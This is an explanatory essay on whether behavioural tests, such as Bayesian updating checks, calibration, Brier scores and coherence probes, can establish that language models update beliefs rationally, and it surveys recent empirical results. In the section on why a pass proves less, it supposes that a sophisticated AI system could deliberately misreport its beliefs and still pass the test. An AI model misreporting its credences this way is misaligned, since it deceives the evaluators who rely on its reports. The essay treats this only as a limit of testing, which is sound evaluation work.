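# Can behavioural tests establish that an AI system updates its beliefs rationally?

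## What is rational updating, and what is a behavioural test of it?

Rational updating means revising degrees of belief in response to evidence, according to the rules of probability theory. Philosophers and statisticians developed those rules with people in mind, but researchers now apply them to language models, AI systems that write text by assigning probabilities to the possible next words and picking among them. Such a system can read a patient's notes and estimate a 20% chance of heart disease, then give an estimate of 43% after reading a test result. The example leaves open whether the estimate changed by the right amount, and whether the system held a belief that changed or only wrote a second number.

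Most people who ask whether a model updates rationally can study only its behaviour, because the companies that build the strongest models mostly keep the networks private and sell access through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Access to the network would not settle the question either. As Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, decoding a piece of information from a model's internal activity shows that the information is available there, but not that it governs what the model does.

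A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, not measurements of activity inside the network. The outputs include the probabilities the model gives to its possible next words, where the interface reveals them.

### Credence, coherence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms that most Bayesians accept as the core of their theory.

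Coherence requires credences held at the same time to obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who violates these axioms by having credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If she pays for bets in proportion to her credences, she will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet will pay out, so she will spend $105 to get back $100.

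Conditionalization governs change. On learning evidence E and nothing else, the new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

Conditioning on E sets the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another before, it still is afterwards.

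Suppose a factory pump may have a worn bearing, and an engineer's credence that it does (her prior) is 0.20. A vibration alarm goes off with probability 0.90 if the bearing is worn and 0.30 if it is in good order. The alarm goes off. Bayes' theorem gives her new credence, the posterior:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

= (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 3/7, or about 0.43

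The same calculation can be done in whole numbers. Of 1,000 such pumps, 200 have worn bearings, and 180 of those set off the alarm. The other 800 are in good order, and 240 of those set it off. So 180 of the 420 alarms come from worn bearings.

The theorem has a second form, in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the credence in it divided by the credence in its negation, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

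posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the prior odds are 0.20/0.80, or 1/4, and the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.30, or 3. The posterior odds are therefore 3/4, which again corresponds to a credence of 3/7.

The odds form is more useful for testing because it separates the reasoner's prior from the effect of the evidence. An engineer who began at 0.01 and heard the same alarm should end at about 0.03. If she does, she has updated exactly as well as her colleague who ended at 0.43. Neither norm determines the right prior, and Bayesians disagree about whether priors must meet any requirement beyond coherence. So a tester who wants to judge the updating, rather than the accuracy of the final number, must either write the prior into the problem or find out what the system's own prior was.

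Conditionalization is the standard norm for change, though philosophers have proposed others, partly because it treats evidence as certain once learned. Richard Jeffrey's counterexample was a gambler who looks at a dark sky and becomes more confident, without becoming certain, that the racecourse will be muddy. Jeffrey's rule covers such cases by taking an average:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) × P_new(E) + P_old(H | not-E) × P_new(not-E)

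Suppose the engineer hears an alarm across a noisy hall and is only 0.80 confident that it came from this pump. If she knew that the pump's alarm was silent, her credence in a worn bearing would drop to 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03. Her new credence should therefore be 0.80 × 3/7 + 0.20 × 0.03, or about 0.35. When the evidence is certain, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

Another objection is that conditionalization, read strictly, forbids changing one's probabilities through reasoning alone. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed a long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and he rightly grew more confident in the theory, though he had learned no new astronomical fact. This is a practical problem for anyone testing a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, since its probabilities can change while the evidence stays fixed. In *Beliefs and Behavior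 in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability several times after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which stretch of reasoning preceded the answer. A tester who compares one answer before the evidence with one answer after it may be measuring that variation.

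### What a tester can observe

A tester who gives a language model the pump problem can record three things. The first is the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next word after being asked whether the bearing is worn. The second is the number it writes when asked for a probability. The third is the choice it makes, such as whether to stop the pump or let it run.

None of these can simply be read as a credence. The next-word probability is about words, and a model may divide it among several ways of saying the same thing. The stated number is text, and training may have pushed it towards sounding modest or sure. A choice depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. If missing a fault is twice as bad as stopping needlessly, an agent who minimizes expected loss stops the pump whenever her credence in the fault is above 1/3. When she switches from running the pump to stopping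 it, the tester learns only that her credence crossed 1/3.

The three measures can disagree. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared next-word probabilities with stated confidence in GPT-Instruct and ChatGPT. On questions about less familiar matters, the confidence computed from word probabilities fell very low, while the models' worded judgments of their own knowledge stayed overconfident. This shows that the two measures can disagree, but both models are long out of date, so it doesn't show how much they disagree in current systems.

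More recent work compares models' statements with their choices. Okcu and colleagues had a model steer through a maze drawn in text. In three failures that they present as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction and yet chose that direction. Three selected cases cannot show how often this happens, and the paper's main measurements are of the model's internal activity, so they are not behavioural. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested models at a far larger scale, in games where players cannot see everything. It compared each model's stated beliefs with the posterior that a player should hold against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the stated beliefs lay 0.250 to 0.288 from that posterior. Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities would have scored 0.34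 to 0.35, only somewhat worse than the models. Where the models' moves responded to the state of the game at all, their rate of agreement with the stated beliefs was above chance by 0.19 for Qwen and 0.17 for Mistral, but 0.04 below chance for OLMo. The prompts may explain some of the mismatch, because the question about beliefs specified an opponent whom nobody can exploit, while the request for a move specified no opponent.

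*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check a model's statements against its choices without assuming anything about what the model values. The researchers gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captures all the information behind the model's decision, then among patients given the same probability, such as 30%, those the model diagnosed should be ill no more often than the others. In all sixteen pairings of a model with a set of patients, the decision carried some further information about who was ill. Adding the decision to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the disease by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by about 15% for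 Llama 4 Scout.

The gap seems to narrow as models improve. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models sixteen questions about each case, including requests for a probability, bets, and decisions with stated penalties for each kind of error. They inferred a single number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict held-back answers. This worked well for the most capable models. Weaker models tended to need a higher degree of belief before acting when the choice was framed as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. For those models especially, we can't assume that a result about one kind of output holds for another.

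### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose a model answers the pump problem with 0.43. Someone might conclude any of the following:

- The fit claim: the system's outputs agree with conditionalization on the cases tried.
- The as-if claim: the system is an as-if Bayesian, meaning that its behaviour matches that of an agent who conditionalizes, whatever produces the behaviour, and does so across cases that nobody has tried yet.
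- The belief claim: the system holds belief-like representations, internal states that stand for how things are and that it uses in choosing acts, and it revises them by conditionalization.

A model that stored the answer to the pump problem from its training text would satisfy only the fit claim. If the prior is changed to 0.25, the correct posterior becomes 1/2 and the stored answer is wrong.

Getting from the as-if claim to the belief claim is harder. Smolin and Wilder's inferred number predicted the strongest models' choices even in subject areas and framings that they had left out when fitting their predictor. This supports only something close to the as-if claim, because they studied agreement among outputs on a fixed case more than change under new evidence. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A sceptic could respond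 in the same way to representation theorems, which prove that one can describe anyone with suitably orderly preferences as maximizing expected utility for some credences and utilities.

In 2006, the biologist Alex Kacelnik made a related distinction between three meanings of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists tend to mean a process, in which a person reaches a belief or choice by reasoning. Economists mean consistency, where choices fit together as if they all served one goal. Biologists mean success, or behaviour that promotes survival and reproduction. The belief claim is about process. The fit and as-if claims are closest to the economists' consistency, and none of the three claims is about success.

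These are not interchangeable. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) reports a finding by Kacelnik and two colleagues that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. The same is true in the factory example. An engineer with a wildly wrong prior can conditionalize perfectly and still wreck her pumps, while one who replaces every bearing each spring may do very well with no credences about bearings. For a language model, the nearest counterpart of biological success is a good score in training. Whether selection for success favours Bayesian beliefs or only Bayesian behaviour is a separate dispute.

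### Why failing tells more than passing

Each of the three claims predicts certain outputs, so a different output can rule the claim out, provided the tester has worked out the prediction correctly, which can be difficult. Suppose the model answers the pump problem with 0.35. It has not conditionalized on the alarm, but Jeffrey's rule gives 0.35 for someone who thinks the alarm report has a 0.80 probability of being correct. A model might discount the report in this way, because much of the text that models learn from treats second-hand reports with caution. The answer therefore refutes the claim that the system took the alarm as certain and conditionalized on it. To rule out the looser claim that the system updated rationally, the tester must first establish how much it trusted the report.

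A pass proves less, and Yamin and colleagues work out how much less for their own tests. They require that the decision carry no information beyond the stated probability, and that as this probability rises, the model shift towards acts that are appropriate if the disease is present. They prove that data meet both conditions exactly when a roughly rational agent who sincerely held the stated probabilities could have produced the data. Without assumptions about what the model values, outputs from a single task can't establish anything stronger. They still describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report than to proving" it, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could deliberately misreport its beliefs and pass. The first condition alone is even weaker, since a system that picked both its probabilities and its acts at random would meet it.

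By Bayes' theorem, a pass supports a hypothesis more strongly the more likely the pass is under that hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model is an as-if Bayesian, and the rival is that it has stored the answers to textbook problems. Both predict a correct answer to a textbook problem, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a correct answer should barely change the tester's view. If the problem has new numbers, the rival predicts failure, so a pass should change her view a lot. No behavioural test can distinguish an as-if Bayesian that has belief-like representations from one that lacks them, because the two behave alike by definition, so their likelihood ratio is always 1. A tester can favour one of them only through her prior, using what she knows about how systems come to behave this way.

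## What does good calibration show?

The most common behavioural test of a model's probabilities compares them with what happens. A system is calibrated if, for each probability x, a share x of the claims to which it gives that probability turn out true. Testers like this standard because they need only the forecasts and the outcomes, and don't have to work out what the system should have believed in any one case.

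### How the test works

A tester sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, so that one bin holds every forecast from 0 to 0.1, the next every forecast from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. For each bin she compares the average forecast with the share of claims that came true. If she plots one against the other, a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average distance from it:

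ECE = sum over bins of (share of all forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − share that came true|

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.8 to 60 claims, of which 45 (75%) are true, and 0.3 to 40 claims, of which 16 (40%) are true. Its probabilities are 0.05 too high on the 60 claims and 0.10 too low on the 40, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Even a perfectly calibrated system will rarely have a measured calibration error of exactly zero, because of luck. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had language models estimate success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks and calculated how much error luck alone could produce. Where each rate was based on 40 tasks, luck could account for an expected calibration error (ECE) of around 4 percentage points, and every model's error fell within that range. Where each rate was based on 1,507 tasks, luck could account for only 0.6 points,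 so the models' errors of 2.1 to 4.5 points were real, though small.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Ann says "30%" every day. Ben says "50%" on half the days and "10%" on the rest, and it rains on 50% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ann never changes her forecast. So a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without updating at all.

### Scoring rules and the parts of the Brier score

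A tester can tell Ann and Ben apart with a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The most widely used is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence. If her credence in rain is q and she reports p, she expects a penalty of:

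q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the term q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p = q, so she does best by announcing her actual credence. Some reasonable-looking penalties reward misreporting. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, a forecaster with credence 0.3 in rain would expect to lose 0.3 + 0.4p, so she would do best by announcing that rain was impossible (p = 0).

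In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that forecast. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate. Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times (1 − the base rate), which depends on the weather, not the forecaster.

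| | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Ben's entire advantage is in resolution. On every day, the frequency that goes with his forecast differs from the base rate by 0.2, so his resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. A forecaster can't achieve any resolution unless his forecasts vary with the events, so resolution is evidence that he uses some kind of information, but not that he conditionalizes. Ben might be following a rule he read somewhere, such as "say 50% if it's cloudy and 10% if it isn't".

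In real forecasts, the parts of a Brier score can differ greatly in size. *Scalable Delphi* reports a score of 0.129 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which is the sum of a calibration error of 0.006 and base-rate uncertainty of 0.163, minus resolution of 0.040. Better calibration could have improved that score by at most 0.006. Most of the remaining penalty came from outcomes that the model's estimates didn't separate.

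A well-calibrated system can also be wrong about individual cases. Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients a 0.7 probability of having a disease. For 50 of them, the evidence in their notes supports 0.9, and for the other 50 it supports 0.5. About 45 patients in the first group and 25 in the second will be ill, or 70 out of 100. The system is therefore calibrated, even though its probability for every patient differs by 0.2 from what the evidence supports.

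*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) considers an expert who knows the true probabilities and wants to mislead his client, but has to pass a calibration test. For processes whose statistical behaviour is stable over time, he can produce any pattern of forecasts that comes from blurring the true probabilities together while preserving their averages, and no others. The test therefore stops him from exaggerating how much he knows, but lets him withhold as much as he likes. A system that failed to take in half of a patient's notes could also pass.

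### Why a coherent agent expects to be calibrated

In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid established a connection between calibration and rational updating in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. He imagined a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each evening, knowing how all his earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster is coherent and conditionalizes, so all his forecasts come from a single probability distribution, conditioned on what he has learned so far.

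A tester then selects some of the days by any rule she likes, as long as she decides whether to include a day before seeing its weather. She could take every day with a forecast close to 30%, or every day that follows a rainy one. Dawid proved that if the selected days go on forever, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between his average forecast on them and the share of them on which it rains will shrink to zero. Under his own probabilities, each day's error has an expected value of zero given everything he knows, which keeps the errors from building up in one direction, so their average shrinks towards zero.

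This theorem is about what the forecaster expects, and he may be mistaken. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, but his forecasts will be badly wrong within a week. So poor calibration may reflect a bad prior rather than bad updating. According to Dawid, a coherent forecaster will actually become calibrated if, roughly, his prior spreads its weight over a family of hypotheses that includes the true one, and the data can identify the true one.

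Dawid considered his result a problem for the theory of coherence. His forecaster gives zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, so no record of failure, however long, can give him a coherent reason to say "20%" when he is inclined to say "30%", though any sensible person would make that correction. Dawid wondered whether a prior could take the forecaster's track record into account and so avoid the conflict, and Oakes (1985) proved that none could.

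The theorem also requires feedback, which most tests of language models don't provide. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, examined forecasters who don't learn the outcomes as they go along. Such a forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of events she regards as interchangeable only if she also thinks they are independent. Suppose she gives probability 0.5 to each of 100 claims that will all be true if one candidate wins an election and all be false otherwise. She is certain to look miscalibrated, even though there is nothing wrong with her credences. A model could look miscalibrated for the same reason if a researcher gives it a fixed list of questions about related events.

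The most useful part of Dawid's theorem for a tester may be the freedom to choose which days to check. If rain comes in spells, it will rain on more than 30% of the days that follow a rainy day, so Ann, who always says "30%", will fail on those days even though she passes overall. A tester can therefore check whether a forecaster has used a piece of evidence by grouping the forecasts according to that evidence and checking calibration within each group. Showing a system the evidence and measuring how its probabilities change tests this more directly.

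### Passing without knowing anything

Ann needs to know how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing this. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecasts as badly calibrated as possible. The opponent can defeat any fixed forecasting rule, for example by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But if the forecaster can choose her forecasts partly at random, she can bring them as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does.

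In one simple method, the forecaster uses only round numbers (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and keeps a record of how accurate each has been. It can't have rained too rarely on the days when she said 0%, or too often on the days when she said 100%. So somewhere on the scale there is either a number with an accurate record, which she can use again, or a pair of neighbours, such as 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one. She picks between such a pair at random. Rain would make the record for 40% worse if she picked 40%, but improve the record for 50% if she picked 50%. A dry day would do the reverse. With suitably chosen odds, these effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains. The method requires that the weather not depend on which number she picks.

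More complicated tests of the same kind don't help. As *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) explains, Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test is likely to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can find a strategy that is likely to pass too. The reasoning again involves a game against Nature. If the ignorant forecaster knew which probabilities Nature was using, he could announce them and would probably pass. Roughly, by the minimax theorem from game theory, if he has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies, he also has a single random strategy that does about as well against all of them. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) calls a test that can be beaten this way manipulable. If the forecaster is strategic, the tester can predict the result of such a test before seeing any data.

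These theorems are a greater concern when hiring a forecaster than when testing a language model on a fixed list of questions. The random methods depend on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast, so a model that gets no feedback during the test can't use them. The more realistic danger is that the model behaves like Ann. Training on thousands of resolved questions could teach it how often questions of a given type resolve "yes", and it could then be well calibrated on new questions without using any information specific to them.

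### Tests that are harder to pass

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg responded to the negative results in 2006 by proving that there is a test which never rejects the true probabilities and which no random strategy is guaranteed to pass. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test without this assumption.

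Their test requires more from the forecaster. Before any data arrive, he must submit a theory that gives the probability of rain after every possible history, including histories that will never occur. The tester then marks out regions around a fixed list of possible weather sequences, small enough that the theory gives them almost no probability. She rejects the theory if the actual sequence isn't on the list but falls in one of these regions however small she makes them. A true theory has probability zero of being rejected. If the forecaster chose his theory at random, he will fail on all but a "topologically small" set of sequences.

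However, a set can be small in this sense and still be very probable. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that for any finite list of processes that might be generating the data, an ignorant forecaster can arrange to pass with probability close to 1 under each of them. Still, the demand for a whole theory is easier to meet with a language model than with a human expert, because a tester can restart the model as often as she likes and show it a different history each time.

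The tester can also make the test harder by assuming something about the data. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* shows that if she knows the order of the outcomes carries no information, she can use a test that looks only at the forecasts actually made and that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate. The negative results apply to testers who rule nothing out in advance.

Another option is to test several forecasters together. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts that the group makes. If it rains on half the days when Ann says "30%" and Ben says "50%", Ann fails and Ben passes. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass whatever the others do. If the group includes such a forecaster, an ignorant one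 has a chance of passing only for a topologically small set of processes. The test only works if someone in the group is well informed, because if Ben always made the same forecasts as Ann, both would pass.

### What language models do

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models carried useful information about which of their answers were right. The following year OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions after its initial training on text, but less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible reason. If people prefer answers that sound sure, training on their ratings will reward models for sounding sure.

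Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. To study this pattern, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at death of a person of a given sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The correct probabilities come from US life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. Their confidence therefore rose by only 46 points between the two ranges, instead of the correct 82. The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared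 with 0.150 for the other six.

Newer models still aren't consistently well calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit from September 2026, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester, but they were compared with only one person, and the benchmark ranks models by Brier score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration.

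*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the most severe miscalibration. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average probability was 0.617, but it solved only 9, or about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 0.5 to every problem.

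The probabilities still contained some information. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher probability about 71% of the time (counting ties as half). But splitting the score using the paper's figures for each band of probabilities gives a calibration error of about 0.27 and a resolution of only about 0.01. The way the model chose the problems probably inflated its probabilities further, because keeping only the high values from a set of noisy estimates leaves estimates that are too high on average. That selection can hardly explain a gap of 50 points, though.

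Forecasts of real events are a better test of how a model uses evidence, because it can't have memorized the outcomes if they came after its training. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects some early results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. In 2024 the best language models had Brier scores of 0.122 to 0.136, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. These scores can't be compared directly with scores on other question sets, where the base-rate uncertainty may differ.

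Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 to eight models, with and without letting them search material published before that date. Searching improved every model's Brier score. On the 54 questions also priced on the prediction market Polymarket, every model did worse than the market when it couldn't search, but six of the eight came close to the market or slightly beat it when they could. This is fairly good evidence that the models' probabilities respond usefully to information. It doesn't show that they respond by the right amount, and on 11 questions searching turned forecasts that had been better than a coin toss into forecasts worse than one.

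In the same experiment, accuracy and calibration did not always go together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly equal Brier scores, about 0.17 and 0.18, but Astra's ECE was 0.058 and Opus's was 0.110. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 287 forecasts fell evenly into ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, so Astra's result is no sign of miscalibration. For one of the weaker models, Qwen3.6-35B, searching improved the Brier score but worsened calibration.

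*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. If models are this alike, testing them against one another, as in cross-calibration, may reveal little about what they have all missed.

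All these results concern the probabilities that models report, and models may have better estimates internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal in models' internal activity of whether an answer was correct. That signal was almost unrelated to the one that correlated with the model's stated confidence. An overconfident statement may therefore come from a fault in how the model reports its confidence.

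### Calibrated but incoherent

A system can also be calibrated while its probabilities contradict one another. Suppose a tester asks about many claims, half of which are true. When she asks how likely each claim is to be true, the system always says 0.5. When she asks how likely each claim is to be false, it says 0.9 for half of them, of which 90% are false, and 0.1 for the rest, of which 10% are false. The system is perfectly calibrated on both questions, yet its two probabilities for each claim add up to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1.

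In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) looked for this kind of inconsistency in Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text and is trained to make calibrated decisions. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked Jev whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked which of the three applied. This method doesn't require knowing the correct labels, because probability theory determines how the answers must relate to each other.

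The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between identical requests would explain. When the researchers asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The researchers also tested Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model. For its next-word probabilities, the difference was 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs it answered "no" to both a statement and its negation. When it wrote its probabilities as numbers, the difference was 0.122, and it tended to answer "yes" to both instead. At least some of the incoherence therefore comes from how the tester extracts the probability.

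Li and colleagues' results show what a calibration curve for Jev would and wouldn't reveal, although they didn't measure one. Jev gave an average probability of 0.380 to statements that a particular label applied, and exactly one in three of those statements is true. A calibration test on these yes/no questions would detect that excess, but a test on the question of which label applies would not, because Jev's answers to that question always add up to 1. Neither test would detect errors that go in opposite directions on different texts. The total of Qwen's written probabilities missed 1 by an average of 0.122 when direction is ignored, but by 0.054 when misses above and below 1 cancel out.

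A proper scoring rule does penalize incoherence if the tester scores both a claim and its negation. Suppose a system gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.9 to its negation. Lowering both numbers by 0.2, to 0.3 and 0.7, would make them add up to 1. It would also reduce the system's total Brier penalty from 1.06 to 0.98 if the claim is true, and from 0.26 to 0.18 if it is false. Mathematicians have proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better however things turn out.

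## Do the system's probabilities move as Bayes' theorem requires?

Calibration tests assess the probabilities a system ends up with. To test the updating itself, a tester can ask for a probability, present some evidence, ask again, and compare the change with the one Bayes' theorem requires. She can find the required posterior in two ways. She can set a problem in which probability theory fixes the answer, such as drawing balls from an urn whose contents she has described. Or she can ask the system for its own prior and likelihoods (how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis) and calculate the posterior from them.

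The two methods can give opposite results. An engineer who misremembers how often working pumps set off the alarm will reach the wrong posterior, but it may be exactly what her own beliefs imply.

### Problems with a known answer

Psychologists have set problems with known answers since the 1960s. In an experiment by Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards, people watched an experimenter draw poker chips from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours, and after each draw they estimated how likely it was that the chips came from each bag. Their estimates typically moved in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism.

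In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar task with coins, and took the probability of "heads" as the next word to be the model's estimate. Before seeing any flips, every model leaned towards heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction training mostly ignored it and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Actual flips had more effect. Three flips noticeably improved the estimates, though even 100 didn't fully correct them.

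To study the updating, the researchers showed the models 100 flips of a coin that landed heads with probability 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the rest. A Bayesian who thinks that the bias is fixed, and that all biases are equally likely, can keep two counts, a for heads and b for tails, both starting at 1. Each flip adds 1 to one of the counts, and the probability that the next flip lands heads is a/(a + b). This rule didn't fit the models' behaviour, but a modified rule did, in some cases almost perfectly:

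new a = γ × old a + (1 if the flip was heads, otherwise 0), and likewise for b with tails

This is the ordinary rule when γ is 1, and older flips count for less when γ is smaller. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In a long sequence, the latest flip has a weight of 1 − γ in the estimate, which is 0.69 for Gemma and 0.09 for Mistral. Under the ordinary rule, its weight after 100 flips is about 0.01.

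Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors, not faulty updates. That is hard to accept for the models with a low γ. At a γ of 0.31, the prior has almost no influence after five flips, so it can't explain why the estimate keeps jumping. But a low γ may be reasonable, because anyone who suspects that the coin could change should discount old flips, and in this experiment the coin did change.

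In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on coins that stayed the same. The models had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%. Accuracy also depended on how the flips were divided into messages, although Bayes' theorem gives the same answer however they are divided. The average error of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was about 26 percentage points when each flip came in its own message, 15 when ten flips came in each message, and 18 when all 100 came at once.

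The same researchers also tested whether models use what they have inferred. They divided film viewers into four types, based on real ratings, and told the models how each type rated each film on average. They then revealed 50 ratings by a new viewer, with the films' names removed, and asked which type the viewer belonged to and how he would rate another film. These answers should be connected:

P(rating) = sum over types of P(type) × P(rating given that type)

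The table shows how far each model's answers were from the correct posterior, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Error about the viewer's type | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
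| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

Within the Qwen family, each larger model was closer to the right answer about the type but further from the right answer about the rating. Part of the rating error is unavoidable, because the models saw only average ratings and the calculation used the full distributions. That does not clearly explain why the error grew with size. The larger models may have put too much probability on a single rating, as they did with the coins.

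Samanta and colleagues then asked the models to predict the rating assuming the viewer belonged to each type in turn. When they combined these answers using each model's own probabilities for the types, several models' predictions improved. A coherent system's predictions would have stayed the same, because the formula makes the combined prediction equal to the direct one. They found a similar gap in simulated medical conversations, although no one can compute a correct posterior for those. The strongest models gave a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's actual way of describing symptoms, such as exaggerating or playing them down, but did not reliably use this to judge how urgent the case was.

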